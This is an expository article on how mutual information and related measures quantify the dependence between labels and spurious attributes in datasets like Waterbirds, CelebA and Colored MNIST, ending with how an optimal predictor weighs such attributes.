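# Mutual information between labels and spurious attributes in training data, and why it makes core features hard to learn

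## Labels, core features, spurious attributes and the groups they form

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical association between the class a model has to predict and some other property of the input. The association holds in the training data but disappears or changes in the data the model meets later. A model that predicts from that property can score very well on its training data and then fail on the later data. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists shortcuts, dataset bias, group robustness and simplicity bias among the many names for this problem.

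The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They made it by pasting birds cut from one set of photographs onto backgrounds from another, either water (ocean or lake) or forest. The model has to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds, so the type of bird is the label, Y, and the background is the attribute, A. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. A model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly.

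Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with blond hair as the label and the person's recorded sex as the attribute. Nobody planted this correlation; it came with the photographs. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the counts for both datasets:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
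| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

Each row is a group: all the examples that share one combination of label and attribute value. In Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* (2021) calls the two groups where bird and background match the majority groups and the other two the minority groups. CelebA doesn't divide as neatly. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so "man" almost guarantees "not blond". But "woman" predicts little, since three in four women are not blond either. Non-blond women are the largest of the four groups, even though they break the supposed pairing of women with blond hair.

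Colored MNIST adds colour to the grey handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, and it has two common versions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) labels each digit as low (0–4) or high (5–9), then flips a random quarter of the labels. It colours each image red or green so that colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. Predicting the label from the digit gives at most 75% accuracy, while predicting it from colour gives 80% or 90% on the training sets but 10% on the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. The other version has ten classes and a typical colour for each digit, with an adjustable amount of random variation around that colour; less variation makes colour a more reliable guide to the label.

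### What counts as core and what counts as spurious

Core features, C, are the parts of the input whose relation to the label stays the same between training and test, such as the shape of the bird. They need not predict the label perfectly. The digit in the two-colour MNIST predicts it correctly only three times in four, but that rate is the same in both training and test data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats every input as a combination of these stable components and attributes whose distribution may shift.

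Papers define a spurious attribute differently. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, requires only that the attribute change the probability of some label in the training data: P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires that the attribute add information about the label beyond what the core features give during training, and add none in deployment. Colour in the two-colour MNIST fails this stricter definition. It adds information in training, because it partly reveals which labels the researchers flipped, but it also adds information at test, where the link between colour and label is reversed rather than absent. The background in Waterbirds fails too, at least for an ideal observer, because anyone who can identify the bird already knows the label, so the background adds nothing even in training. Yet networks trained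 on Waterbirds do rely on the background. The weaker definition is therefore more useful for studying what a real learner will do, and mutual information measures the dependence between label and attribute that this definition requires.

Neither definition settles which attributes to treat as spurious. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that the analyst judges whether a dependence is spurious based on the intended use. For example, a film's genre might be a legitimate clue to its star rating in one application but a spurious one in another.

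### The two-by-two model

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses strings of +1s and −1s instead of photographs, which are hard to analyze mathematically. One block of positions determines the core feature through some function, such as the product of its entries. A second block determines the spurious feature, and the remaining positions are noise. The label always equals the core feature. Each string is drawn so that the two features agree with probability λ and disagree with probability 1 − λ.

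Without the strings, the data reduce to a two-by-two table of label and attribute. Each takes two equally likely values, and they agree with probability λ, the agreement rate. Each of the two majority groups makes up λ/2 of the data, and each of the two minority groups makes up (1 − λ)/2. At λ = 0.9, a thousand training examples split into groups of 450, 450, 50 and 50. At λ = 0.5 the attribute is independent of the label, and at λ = 1 the minority groups are empty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) similarly reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour.

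The balanced table is meant for working out examples by hand, and real datasets fit it to varying degrees. Waterbirds has an agreement rate of 0.95, but it is not balanced because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. CelebA has an agreement rate of only 0.55 when blond is paired with women and non-blond with men, but this rate understates how well being a man predicts non-blond hair.

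### Loss, entropy and mutual information

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It searches for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

θ_ERM = argmin (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

For classifiers, the loss ℓ is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. The loss is 0.15 bits if the model gave the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 3.32 bits if it gave it 0.1. (Most software uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats; one bit is 0.693 nats.) Every example counts equally in the average, so a group's weight is proportional to its size. The 56 waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the total weight.

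Entropy measures uncertainty on the same scale. For the label it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which comes to 1 bit for two equally likely classes. Conditional entropy, H(Y|A), is the uncertainty that remains on average once the attribute is known. In the two-by-two model with λ = 0.9, seeing the attribute turns even odds into nine to one, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. Mutual information is the difference:

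I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

An attribute that agrees with the label nine times in ten removes about half of the uncertainty about the label. Mutual information is zero if and only if the attribute and the label are independent.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, the paper that introduced the ten-colour MNIST, state dataset bias in these terms. Let b(x) be the attribute of image x. A dataset is biased when

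I(b(X_train); Y) ≫ I(b(X_test); Y) ≈ 0

that is, when the attribute says a lot about the label in training and next to nothing at test. (Their remedy is to train the network to discard the attribute from its internal features.) Waterbirds satisfies the condition exactly, because Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set. CelebA does not. Its test set has nearly the same skew as its training set, with blond hair on 2% of the men and 20% of the women. The two-colour MNIST fails the condition for a different reason: at test the colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, and an attribute that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten. Both give 0.531 bits in the balanced model. Mutual information has no sign. Kim and colleagues' statement is best read as the cleanest case of a wider problem, in which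 the relation between attribute and label changes in whatever direction.

Core features also have high mutual information with the label, which makes them useful, so a high value in the training data does not by itself show that a feature is spurious. *FiLoRA* (2026) ranked groups of features by their mutual information with the label in a film dataset and two datasets of acted emotional speech, and found that several groups near the top were mostly spurious. Telling core features from spurious ones requires knowledge from outside the training data about what will stay fixed when the model is in use.

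### Group shift and worst-group accuracy

The most common way to formalise "what will stay fixed" is to hold each group fixed and let the proportions move. Write P_g for the distribution of examples inside group g. Yang and colleagues describe training and test data as two mixtures of the same ingredients:

P_train = Σ α_g P_g and P_test = Σ β_g P_g

where the weights α and β each sum to one. Group shift is the change from α to β. Waterbirds on land look the same at test as in training; there are just more of them. This leaves out some things that happen in practice, such as a background that never appeared in training at all, which Yang and colleagues treat as a separate kind of shift.

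The error rate on any such mixture is the β-weighted average of the error rates on the groups. This average is highest when all the weight falls on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is therefore the lowest accuracy the model can have after any group shift. This metric also works on CelebA, where the test set is itself skewed.

Average accuracy can be high while worst-group accuracy is very low. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, with ERM and measured 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds against 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. They weighted the Waterbirds average by the groups' training proportions because the rare groups are far more common in the evenly split test set. Waterbirds is still used as a benchmark. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar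 (2026) raises worst-group accuracy on it from 57.3% to 85.8% by rebalancing with the true group labels.

Groups can be defined the same way in tasks without images. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained AI agents to answer factual questions with web search and mathematical ones with a Python interpreter, and attached a formatting cue to the factual questions only. When the researchers added the cue to a mathematical question, the agent used web search. The groups are combinations of label (the right tool) and attribute (the cue), and the paper measures reliance on the cue by the gap between worst-group and average risk.

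A learner must use core features if it is evaluated on its worst group or on data where the attribute is independent of the label. ERM itself does not impose this requirement. In the two-by-two model with λ = 0.9, a predictor that copies the attribute scores 90% on training data, 50% on independent data and zero on each minority group. A predictor that copies the core feature scores 100% on all of them. Most real networks score between these two predictors.

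### Where the dependence comes from

Selective collection is the most familiar source of dependence between labels and spurious attributes. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine animal pictures in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, because that is where people photograph them. A network trained on these pictures then misclassifies cows on sandy beaches. Veitch and colleagues give a less visible case, in which a dataset keeps only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies attract that many, but only excellent horror films do. Genre then predicts rating in the dataset, even if it does not among all films.

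A common cause can also make a label and a spurious attribute correlated, without any filtering. In another of Veitch and colleagues' examples, people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers are also quicker to mark a review as helpful. A review's sentiment is then correlated with its helpfulness votes because both depend on the type of product.

In a small sample, a spurious attribute can be associated with the label by chance. If a fair coin flip sets an attribute for each of ten training images, the attribute has about a 5% chance of matching the label on eight or more of them. With twenty such attributes, the chance that at least one does so is about two in three, and a learner has no way to distinguish that accidental match from a real relationship. In *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*,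 Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023) point to a widely used diabetes database of 768 records in which several spurious attributes are strongly associated with the diagnosis.

Mutual information depends only on the joint table of label and attribute, so it can't be used to distinguish these origins. Discarding eight of every nine minority examples from four equal groups gives a λ of 0.9. The same λ results if nothing is discarded but a hidden binary cause sets both label and attribute, each following it 94.7% of the time. The mutual information is 0.531 bits in both cases. Li and colleagues mention a brain-scan task in which the patients with HIV were significantly older than the controls, and it was impossible to tell from the scans alone whether recruitment or something else produced the age gap.

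The right remedy for an association between label and attribute depends on where the association comes from. Veitch and colleagues show that when the input causes the label and a common cause links label and attribute, a model that ignores the attribute makes predictions independent of it overall. When the label causes the input, or when the association is purely spurious and comes from selection alone, the predictions are instead independent of the attribute within each class. The two conditions generally conflict, so a training penalty that enforces the wrong one may discard useful information or leave the model dependent on the attribute.

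## Measuring the dependence between label and attribute

The sizes of the four groups are enough to calculate I(Y;A). Of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, 3,682 (76.8%) show landbirds and 1,113 (23.2%) show waterbirds. These shares give the entropy of the label:

H(Y) = 0.293 + 0.489 = 0.782 bits

This is less than one bit because someone who always guessed "landbird" would already be right three times in four.

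The next step is to split the images by background. There are 3,554 images with a land background, and 56 of them (1.6%) show waterbirds, which leaves 0.117 bits of uncertainty about the label. There are 1,241 with a water background, and 184 of them (14.8%) show landbirds, which leaves 0.605 bits. Weighting each background by its share of the images gives

H(Y|A) = 0.741 × 0.117 + 0.259 × 0.605 = 0.243 bits

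I(Y;A) = H(Y) − H(Y|A) ≈ 0.54 bits

The same steps give a much lower value for CelebA. Blond people make up 14.9% of its 162,770 training images, so H(Y) is 0.608 bits. Among the 68,261 men, 2.0% are blond, and the entropy of the label is 0.143 bits. Among the 94,509 women, 24.2% are blond, and the entropy is 0.799 bits. The weighted average is 0.524 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. Learning that a person is a woman makes hair colour harder to guess, because it raises the chance of blond hair from about one in seven to about one in four. The average entropy over both sexes is still lower than H(Y), as it must be unless label and attribute are independent.

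### Normalised values

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the label, so it is low in a dataset with very imbalanced classes, even when the attribute closely follows the label. In CXRMultisite, a chest X-ray dataset in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, 88.5% of the 338,134 training images are in a single group. At least 88.5% of the images therefore share one label, so H(Y) and I(Y;A) are at most 0.52 bits.

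Dividing by the entropies makes datasets easier to compare. The symmetric version is

2 I(Y;A) / (H(Y) + H(A))

which is 0 under independence and reaches 1 only when label and attribute each determine the other. The alternative is to divide by H(Y) alone, as Yi Li and Nuno Vasconcelos did in 2019 in REPAIR, a method for reweighting biased datasets. That ratio is the fraction of the label's uncertainty that the attribute removes.

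| Quantity | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the label (bits) | 0.782 | 0.608 |
| Entropy of the attribute (bits) | 0.825 | 0.981 |
| Label entropy once the attribute is known (bits) | 0.243 | 0.524 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.538 | 0.084 |
| Normalised, symmetric version | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Normalised by the label's entropy | 0.69 | 0.14 |

The two ratios are close here, but they differ more when the attribute has many values. Suppose the attribute were the image's filename. Each filename belongs to one image and so determines its label, which means that dividing the mutual information by H(Y) gives exactly 1. The symmetric version gives only 0.12, because the entropy of 4,795 distinct filenames is 12.2 bits. Dividing by H(Y) is better for measuring how much of the label a learner could get from the attribute, as long as the attribute's values recur often enough to be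 learned.

Neither ratio fully corrects for a difference between how common the label is and how common the attribute is. CelebA has almost four times as many women as blond people. Even if every blond person in it were a woman, most women would still not be blond, and the mutual information would be only 0.13 bits. The actual value is 64% of that maximum. In Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds (23%) is close to the share of water backgrounds (26%), so putting every waterbird on water would give 0.66 bits. The actual value is 82% of that. The two datasets are much closer as percentages of the maximum than as ratios, which are 0.67 for Waterbirds and 0.11 for CelebA.

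### Correlation and chi-squared

In the balanced two-by-two model, the agreement rate λ fixes every measure of dependence. If label and attribute are both coded as +1 or −1, their product is +1 with probability λ and −1 with probability 1 − λ. Its average is the correlation coefficient:

ρ = 2λ − 1

| Agreement rate λ | Correlation ρ | Mutual information (bits) | Conditional entropy (bits) | ρ²/2 nats, converted to bits |
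|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.180 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.462 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.584 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.721 |

Mutual information does not rise evenly with λ. Moving from λ = 0.5 to 0.75 covers half the distance to perfect agreement but yields less than a fifth of the information. Near λ = 1, small minority groups make a large difference. Raising the share of counterexamples from zero to 1% lowers the mutual information by 0.08 bits.

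The last column comes from a link with the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far a table of proportions departs from what independence would give:

χ² = Σ (P(y,a) − P(y)P(a))² / (P(y)P(a))

In the balanced model, independence would put 1/4 of the data in each cell. The majority cells hold (1 + ρ)/4 and the minority cells (1 − ρ)/4, so each cell is off by ρ/4. Squaring that and dividing by 1/4 gives ρ²/4, and the four cells add up to ρ². The mutual information of the same table, in nats, is

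I(Y;A) = ½ [(1 + ρ) ln(1 + ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)] = ρ²/2 + ρ⁴/12 + …

When dependence is weak, only the first term matters and mutual information is about half of χ², so halving the correlation cuts the mutual information to about a quarter. Even a small amount of mutual information can correspond to a usable shortcut. At λ = 0.6, for example, the mutual information is only 0.03 bits, but a predictor that copies the attribute is right 60% of the time.

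The formula ρ = 2λ − 1 holds only for the balanced table, but χ² equals the squared correlation in any two-by-two table. Waterbirds has a correlation of 0.87, slightly below the 0.90 that the formula gives for its agreement rate. CelebA has a correlation of 0.31, but the formula gives only 0.10 for its agreement rate of 0.55.

Pearson's chi-squared test, the standard test for independence in a table of counts, uses χ² multiplied by the number of examples. That product is about 3,600 for Waterbirds and 15,400 for CelebA. It is higher for CelebA, despite the weaker association, because CelebA has 34 times as many images. The test measures how sure one can be that some dependence exists, so a very large dataset can give a significant result even when the dependence is too weak to matter.

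### Estimating mutual information from a sample

If the attribute is labelled and takes few values, we can estimate mutual information by counting examples and putting the observed proportions into the formulas above. The estimate is slightly too high on average. Even when the label and attribute are independent, chance makes the proportions in a finite sample depart a little from independence, and because mutual information can't be negative, these errors don't cancel out.

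The chi-squared relation gives the size of this bias. For independent variables with k_Y and k_A values, Pearson's statistic averages about (k_Y − 1)(k_A − 1). Dividing by the number of examples n gives χ², and half of that is the mutual information, so the average overestimate is about

(k_Y − 1)(k_A − 1) / 2n nats

For a two-by-two table with the 4,795 images of Waterbirds, the upward bias in mutual information estimated from sample counts is about 0.00015 bits. NICO++, another image dataset in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, has 60 classes, six attribute values and 62,657 training images, and the bias is still only about 0.003 bits. With ten images and a two-by-two table, it is about 0.07 bits, roughly as much as the real dependence in CelebA.

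The filename is the extreme case of this bias. Each value occurs once, so the estimate is as high as possible, but none of that mutual information would carry over to a new image. Shuffling the attribute column destroys any real dependence, so the mutual information recomputed afterward is an estimate of the bias.

The same problem rules out counting for images and for the internal features Z of a network, since practically no two images are identical. One way round it is to train a classifier to predict the label from Z. Its average cross-entropy on held-out data, L, can't be lower than the true conditional entropy, except by chance in a finite test set. This gives a lower bound:

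I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − L

A low result may mean that Z contains little information about the label or that the classifier was too weak to find it. Measuring L on the classifier's own training data overestimates this information if the network has memorised its examples. Replacing the label with the attribute gives a lower bound on I(A;Z), the amount of information about the attribute in the representation, with the same two weaknesses.

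Other neural estimators train a network to give high scores T to real pairs and low scores to pairs that someone has shuffled. A common version uses the bound

I(Y;Z) ≥ E_real[T] − ln E_shuffled[exp(T)]

The exponential makes the second average depend on a few shuffled pairs with very high scores, so the estimate can vary widely between batches and can overshoot the true value when the sample misses those pairs. A more stable version trains the network to pick the real partner from K candidates, but its estimate can't exceed log₂ K bits, or 6 bits with 64 candidates. This limit doesn't matter for a two-class label, which carries at most one bit, but it can make the estimate badly understate the information that a representation keeps about a whole image.

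A third option is to turn images into categories and count those. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and tries to reconstruct them, to sort the compressed images into clusters at the same time. They then tabulated the clusters against the labels. Clustering can only lose information, which lowers the estimate, but using many small clusters brings back the upward bias of small samples. The result depends on the number of clusters and on what the autoencoder preserves.

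### Rare attribute values and the average

Mutual information is an average over attribute values, weighted by how common each value is, so rare values have little weight. Suppose 1% of the images in a balanced two-class dataset have a photographer's watermark, all in the first class. The watermark determines the label wherever it appears, yet I(Y;A) is only 0.01 bits, the same as for an attribute that appears in every image and matches the label 56% of the time. A model that has learned to rely on the watermark will misclassify every watermarked image of the second class.

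The contribution of each value becomes visible with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q)

Mutual information is the weighted average of the divergence between the label's distribution given one attribute value and its overall distribution:

I(Y;A) = Σ P(a) KL(P(Y|a) ‖ P(Y))

In CelebA, the divergence is 0.14 bits for men and 0.04 bits for women. In Waterbirds, it is 0.29 bits for land backgrounds and 1.25 bits for water backgrounds, because waterbirds are rare overall but likely on water. The overall values, 0.08 bits for CelebA and 0.54 bits for Waterbirds, average over these differences.

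*Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should measure bias at this level, one attribute value at a time. It criticises several simpler measures. The probability of the class given the attribute value ignores how common the class is overall. In CelebA, for example, 76% of women are non-blond, but so are 85% of all people in the dataset, so the 76% doesn't mean that women are more likely than average to be non-blond. The paper also objects to conditional entropy, because a distribution can change completely while its entropy stays the same. If the classes split 90 to 10 overall and 10 to 90 when some attribute value is present, the entropy is 0.469 bits in both cases. This objection applies to a single value but not to the average over all values, because H(Y) − H(Y|A) is zero only under independence.

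Their own measure has two parts. The magnitude of bias for a value a is KL(P(Y) ‖ P(Y|a)), and the prevalence is the share of examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above some threshold. Mutual information takes the two distributions in the opposite order, so averaging the magnitudes doesn't give I(Y;A). The reversed order also makes the magnitude infinite whenever a class never occurs with a, as with the watermark. In small datasets, that could easily happen by chance.

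Kuang and colleagues applied the measure to COCO, a collection of web photographs in which skateboards are associated with men, and to COMPAS, a dataset of defendants' races and the reoffending risks a commercial algorithm assigned them. With a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS. In the standard benchmarks it was 1, meaning every example had a biased attribute value.

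They also give a mathematical reason to expect low prevalence outside benchmarks. Both values of a two-valued attribute can be strongly biased only if the attribute and the label have nearly the same proportions and both are close to evenly split. Benchmark designers can arrange this, but it is rare in collected data. CelebA is in between. Based on its group counts, "man" passes the threshold of 0.1 and "woman" does not, which gives a prevalence of 0.42.

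Work on text has gone furthest in testing features one by one. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner and colleagues argued that no single word should be informative about the label in a language-understanding task, and they tested each word for a departure from even odds. In a balanced two-class dataset, a word that occurs 10,000 times and appears with one class 52% of the time is four standard errors from even odds. A word that occurs five times, always with the same class, is only 2.2 standard errors away. Significance tests and divergences are most useful together, because a significance test tends to flag common words with weak associations, while a divergence flags rare words with strong ones, including some that are strong only by chance.

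### Information in core and spurious features together

Looking at each attribute value separately still doesn't show whether the attribute is core or spurious. In film reviews, the word "not" and the title of a widely disliked film may be equally informative about whether a review is negative, although only "not" changes what a sentence means. *FiLoRA* ranked features by mutual information and also measured how far apart the classes were in a model's internal features. It found almost the same separation with only spurious features as with only core ones.

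Once an analyst has decided which features are core, a more useful question is how the attribute's information relates to theirs. The attribute might duplicate what the core features already contain, or it might add to it. Yang and colleagues' model of group shift includes a ratio for this,

P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)

which is above 1 when a label makes an attribute value more likely even after the core features are known. If the core features are left out, the ratio for water backgrounds and waterbirds is 0.95/0.26, or about 3.7. For someone who can identify the bird with certainty, it is 1.

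Partial information decomposition generalises this idea. It splits the total information that core features and attribute have about the label into four parts, none of them negative:

I(Y; C,A) = Uni(Y:C|A) + Uni(Y:A|C) + Red + Syn

Uni(Y:C|A) is unique information, which the core features have and the attribute lacks, and Uni(Y:A|C) is the reverse. Red is redundant information, available from either one. Syn is synergistic information, available only from both together. Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022), in *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, set out how the parts relate to ordinary mutual information:

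I(Y;A) = Uni(Y:A|C) + Red

I(Y;A|C) = Uni(Y:A|C) + Syn

The left side of the last line, I(Y;A|C), is conditional mutual information, the average information the attribute adds about the label once the core features are known. Conditioning on the core features thus removes the redundant information that I(Y;A) includes and adds the synergy that it leaves out.

Dutta and colleagues illustrate the parts with a target made of three coin flips. One source contains the first flip, the second flip, and a scrambled third flip, which is reversed or left unchanged depending on a random bit N. The other source contains the second flip and N. Each flip contributes one bit to a different part: the first is unique to one source, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic because recovering it takes both the scrambled flip and N.

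These are three equations in four unknowns, so a definition of any one part fixes the rest. Dutta and colleagues and Halder and colleagues both use a definition of unique information from 2014:

Uni(Y:A|C) = min I_Q(Y;A|C), over all Q with Q(Y,A) = P(Y,A) and Q(Y,C) = P(Y,C)

One considers every joint distribution Q that keeps the label's relation to the attribute and its relation to the core features as they are in the real data, and picks the one in which the attribute adds the least information about the label beyond what the core features provide. Only those two relations are held fixed, for a practical reason. If the attribute has unique information, a person who sees only the attribute should be able to predict better in some task than a person who sees only the core features, and how well each can do depends only on those two relations. Classical information theory doesn't require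 this choice. An earlier definition of redundancy assigns one bit of redundancy to two sources that reveal separate, independent halves of a two-bit label, even though the sources have no information in common.

The table below applies the 2014 definition to the two-by-two model, the two-colour MNIST training set, and a small example about negation. In the MNIST set, colour matches the label 90% of the time, and we treat low and high digits as equally common. In the negation example, reviews use "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" equally often, and the label is the resulting sentiment. The adjective corresponds to C and "not" to A.

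| Example | Unique to C (bits) | Unique to A (bits) | Redundant (bits) | Synergistic (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two model, λ = 0.9 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-colour MNIST, 90% colour match | 0 | 0.342 | 0.189 | 0.070 | 0.601 |
| Adjective and "not" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the two-by-two model the core feature equals the label, so everything the attribute reveals about the label is redundant. In MNIST the roles are nearly reversed, because colour is more reliable than the digit and the digit has no unique information. The digit still adds a little when combined with colour, because the two are wrong on different images. In the negation example, neither word has any mutual information with the label, but the two together determine it. A dataset can therefore pass every test of individual words and still have an exploitable pattern in pairs of words.

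Redundancy does not reveal which feature a predictor uses. Dutta and colleagues imagine two course scores that are always identical and an admission decision based on only one of them. The joint distribution is the same whichever score the decision uses, so no calculation from that distribution can show which score was used. They therefore call the redundant part a feature's "potential" contribution.

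With more than two features, there are more overlaps to account for. *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) replaces the usual single importance score with three numbers for each feature: its mutual information with the target, its contribution to synergy, and how much of its information is redundant.

### Unique information as a measure of spuriousness

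In a 2024 workshop paper, Halder and colleagues proposed the unique information Uni(Y:A|C) as the measure of how spurious a dataset is, based on Blackwell sufficiency, a concept from statistical decision theory. The core features are Blackwell sufficient for the attribute if someone could use only those features and added randomness to produce a substitute with exactly the same relation to the label as the attribute has. Uni(Y:A|C) is zero if and only if the core features are sufficient in this sense.

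Two-colour MNIST illustrates this condition. Reversing the colour at random 18.75% of the time gives a variable that agrees with the label 75% of the time, just as the digit does. No transformation of the digit alone can match the colour's 90% agreement. Colour is therefore Blackwell sufficient for the digit but not vice versa, so only colour has unique information about the label.

Halder and colleagues proved that unique information never exceeds I(Y;A). Adding features to the spurious set can't lower it, and adding features to the core set can't raise it. They argue that positive unique information makes the spurious feature indispensable and so pushes a model to use it. That is a reasonable account of MNIST, where a predictor without access to colour can't be as accurate on the training data.

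The proposal works less well for the two-by-two model, where unique information is zero at every agreement rate, even 0.99, because the core feature always determines the label. By this measure, such a dataset would have no spuriousness, although it is an idealised version of Waterbirds, where networks do rely on the background. Unique information, like mutual information, has no sign, so the MNIST row of the table would be the same for the test set.

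On Waterbirds, Halder and colleagues found high unique information about the label in the background, more than any information in the birds. Bird type determines the label, so the background's unique information would have been zero with perfect core features. However, their estimator used clusters of compressed images, and compression may remove the details that separate a gull from a landbird. Removing detail from the core features can only raise the background's unique information, so the measured value probably reflects the encoder as well as the dataset. This could help predict what a network will easily extract, but it makes the value hard to compare across encoders.

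*Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the work, changed the proposal. It uses the four parts of the decomposition to anticipate whether an optimal classifier would need one particular feature, either feature alone, or both together. It then checks several candidate measures of spuriousness against simple examples and counterexamples to see what each one captures and misses, and builds a new measure on the decomposition. It also adds an image segmentation step to the estimator and compares the new measure with worst-group accuracy on six benchmark datasets. Both versions require the analyst to divide the input into core and spurious parts before the calculation. If the analyst puts a feature in the wrong part, the calculation will measure the wrong quantity.

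## What the best predictor on the biased data does with the attribute

A learner with unlimited data from the biased distribution and enough capacity to fit any pattern in it would learn the exact probability of each label given the input. No predictor has a lower average loss on that data. Whether this ideal predictor uses the attribute depends on how much information the core features already give about the label.

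### What the attribute adds to the core features

The chain rule for mutual information splits the information that core features and attribute provide together:

I(Y;C,A) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;A|C)

The lowest possible cross-entropy is H(Y|C) for a predictor that uses only the core features and H(Y|C,A) for one that also uses the attribute. Ignoring the attribute therefore raises the lowest possible average training loss by the difference, I(Y;A|C).

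In the two-by-two model, the ideal learner loses nothing by ignoring the attribute, because the core feature equals the label. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes this as one of the most typical cases in research on spurious correlations, where the core features determine the label in training and the spurious ones predict it imperfectly. Trained networks often use the attribute anyway, mostly because it is easier to learn. A network that so far recognises birds only roughly can also gain from using the background, which adds information to its imperfect features.

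In the two-colour MNIST, the core feature is noisy, and the lowest possible loss from the digit alone is 0.81 bits. Adding a colour that matches the label 90% of the time lowers this to 0.40 bits, so a predictor that ignores colour has about twice the lowest possible training loss. Because the predictor with the lowest loss uses colour, better optimisation or more data from the same source would not remove the reason to use it.

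### How the best predictor weighs the attribute

Yang and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of a label as the product of a core term, an attribute term and the frequency of the class:

P(y|c,a) = [P(c|y) / P(c)] × [P(a|y,c) / P(a|c)] × P(y)

With two labels, +1 and −1, dividing one product by the other cancels the denominators. Taking logarithms turns the remaining factors into a sum:

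ln [P(+1|c,a) / P(−1|c,a)] = ln [P(c|+1) / P(c|−1)] + ln [P(a|+1,c) / P(a|−1,c)] + ln [P(+1) / P(−1)]

The left side is the log-odds of the label, and the best guess is +1 whenever it is positive. With balanced classes the last term is zero. The middle term becomes simpler if the core feature and the attribute are independent given the label, which in Waterbirds would mean that, among waterbirds, the bird's appearance is unrelated to the background. If the attribute is also coded as +1 or −1, the rule is

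log-odds = core evidence + a × ln(λ/(1−λ))

The attribute moves the log-odds by the same amount for every input, up or down depending on its value.

Suppose the core feature is a single number c that is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The core evidence is then [(c + 1)² − (c − 1)²]/2 = 2c. At λ = 0.95 the attribute contributes ±2.94, so the best rule predicts +1 if c is above −1.47 when the attribute is +1, but only if c is above 1.47 when the attribute is −1.

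The rule misclassifies an example of class +1 with the matching attribute only if c falls more than 2.47 standard deviations below its mean, so it is right on 99.3% of the majority. With the other attribute value, the rule is right only if c is more than 0.47 standard deviations above its mean, which happens for only 31.8% of the minority. Overall training accuracy is 96.0%. Predicting from the sign of c alone gives 84.1% accuracy in every group.

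| Agreement rate λ | Attribute's contribution to the log-odds | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.75 | ±1.10 | 93.9% | 67.4% | 87.3% |
| 0.9 | ±2.20 | 98.2% | 46.1% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | ±2.94 | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.99 | ±4.60 | 99.95% | 9.7% | 99.0% |

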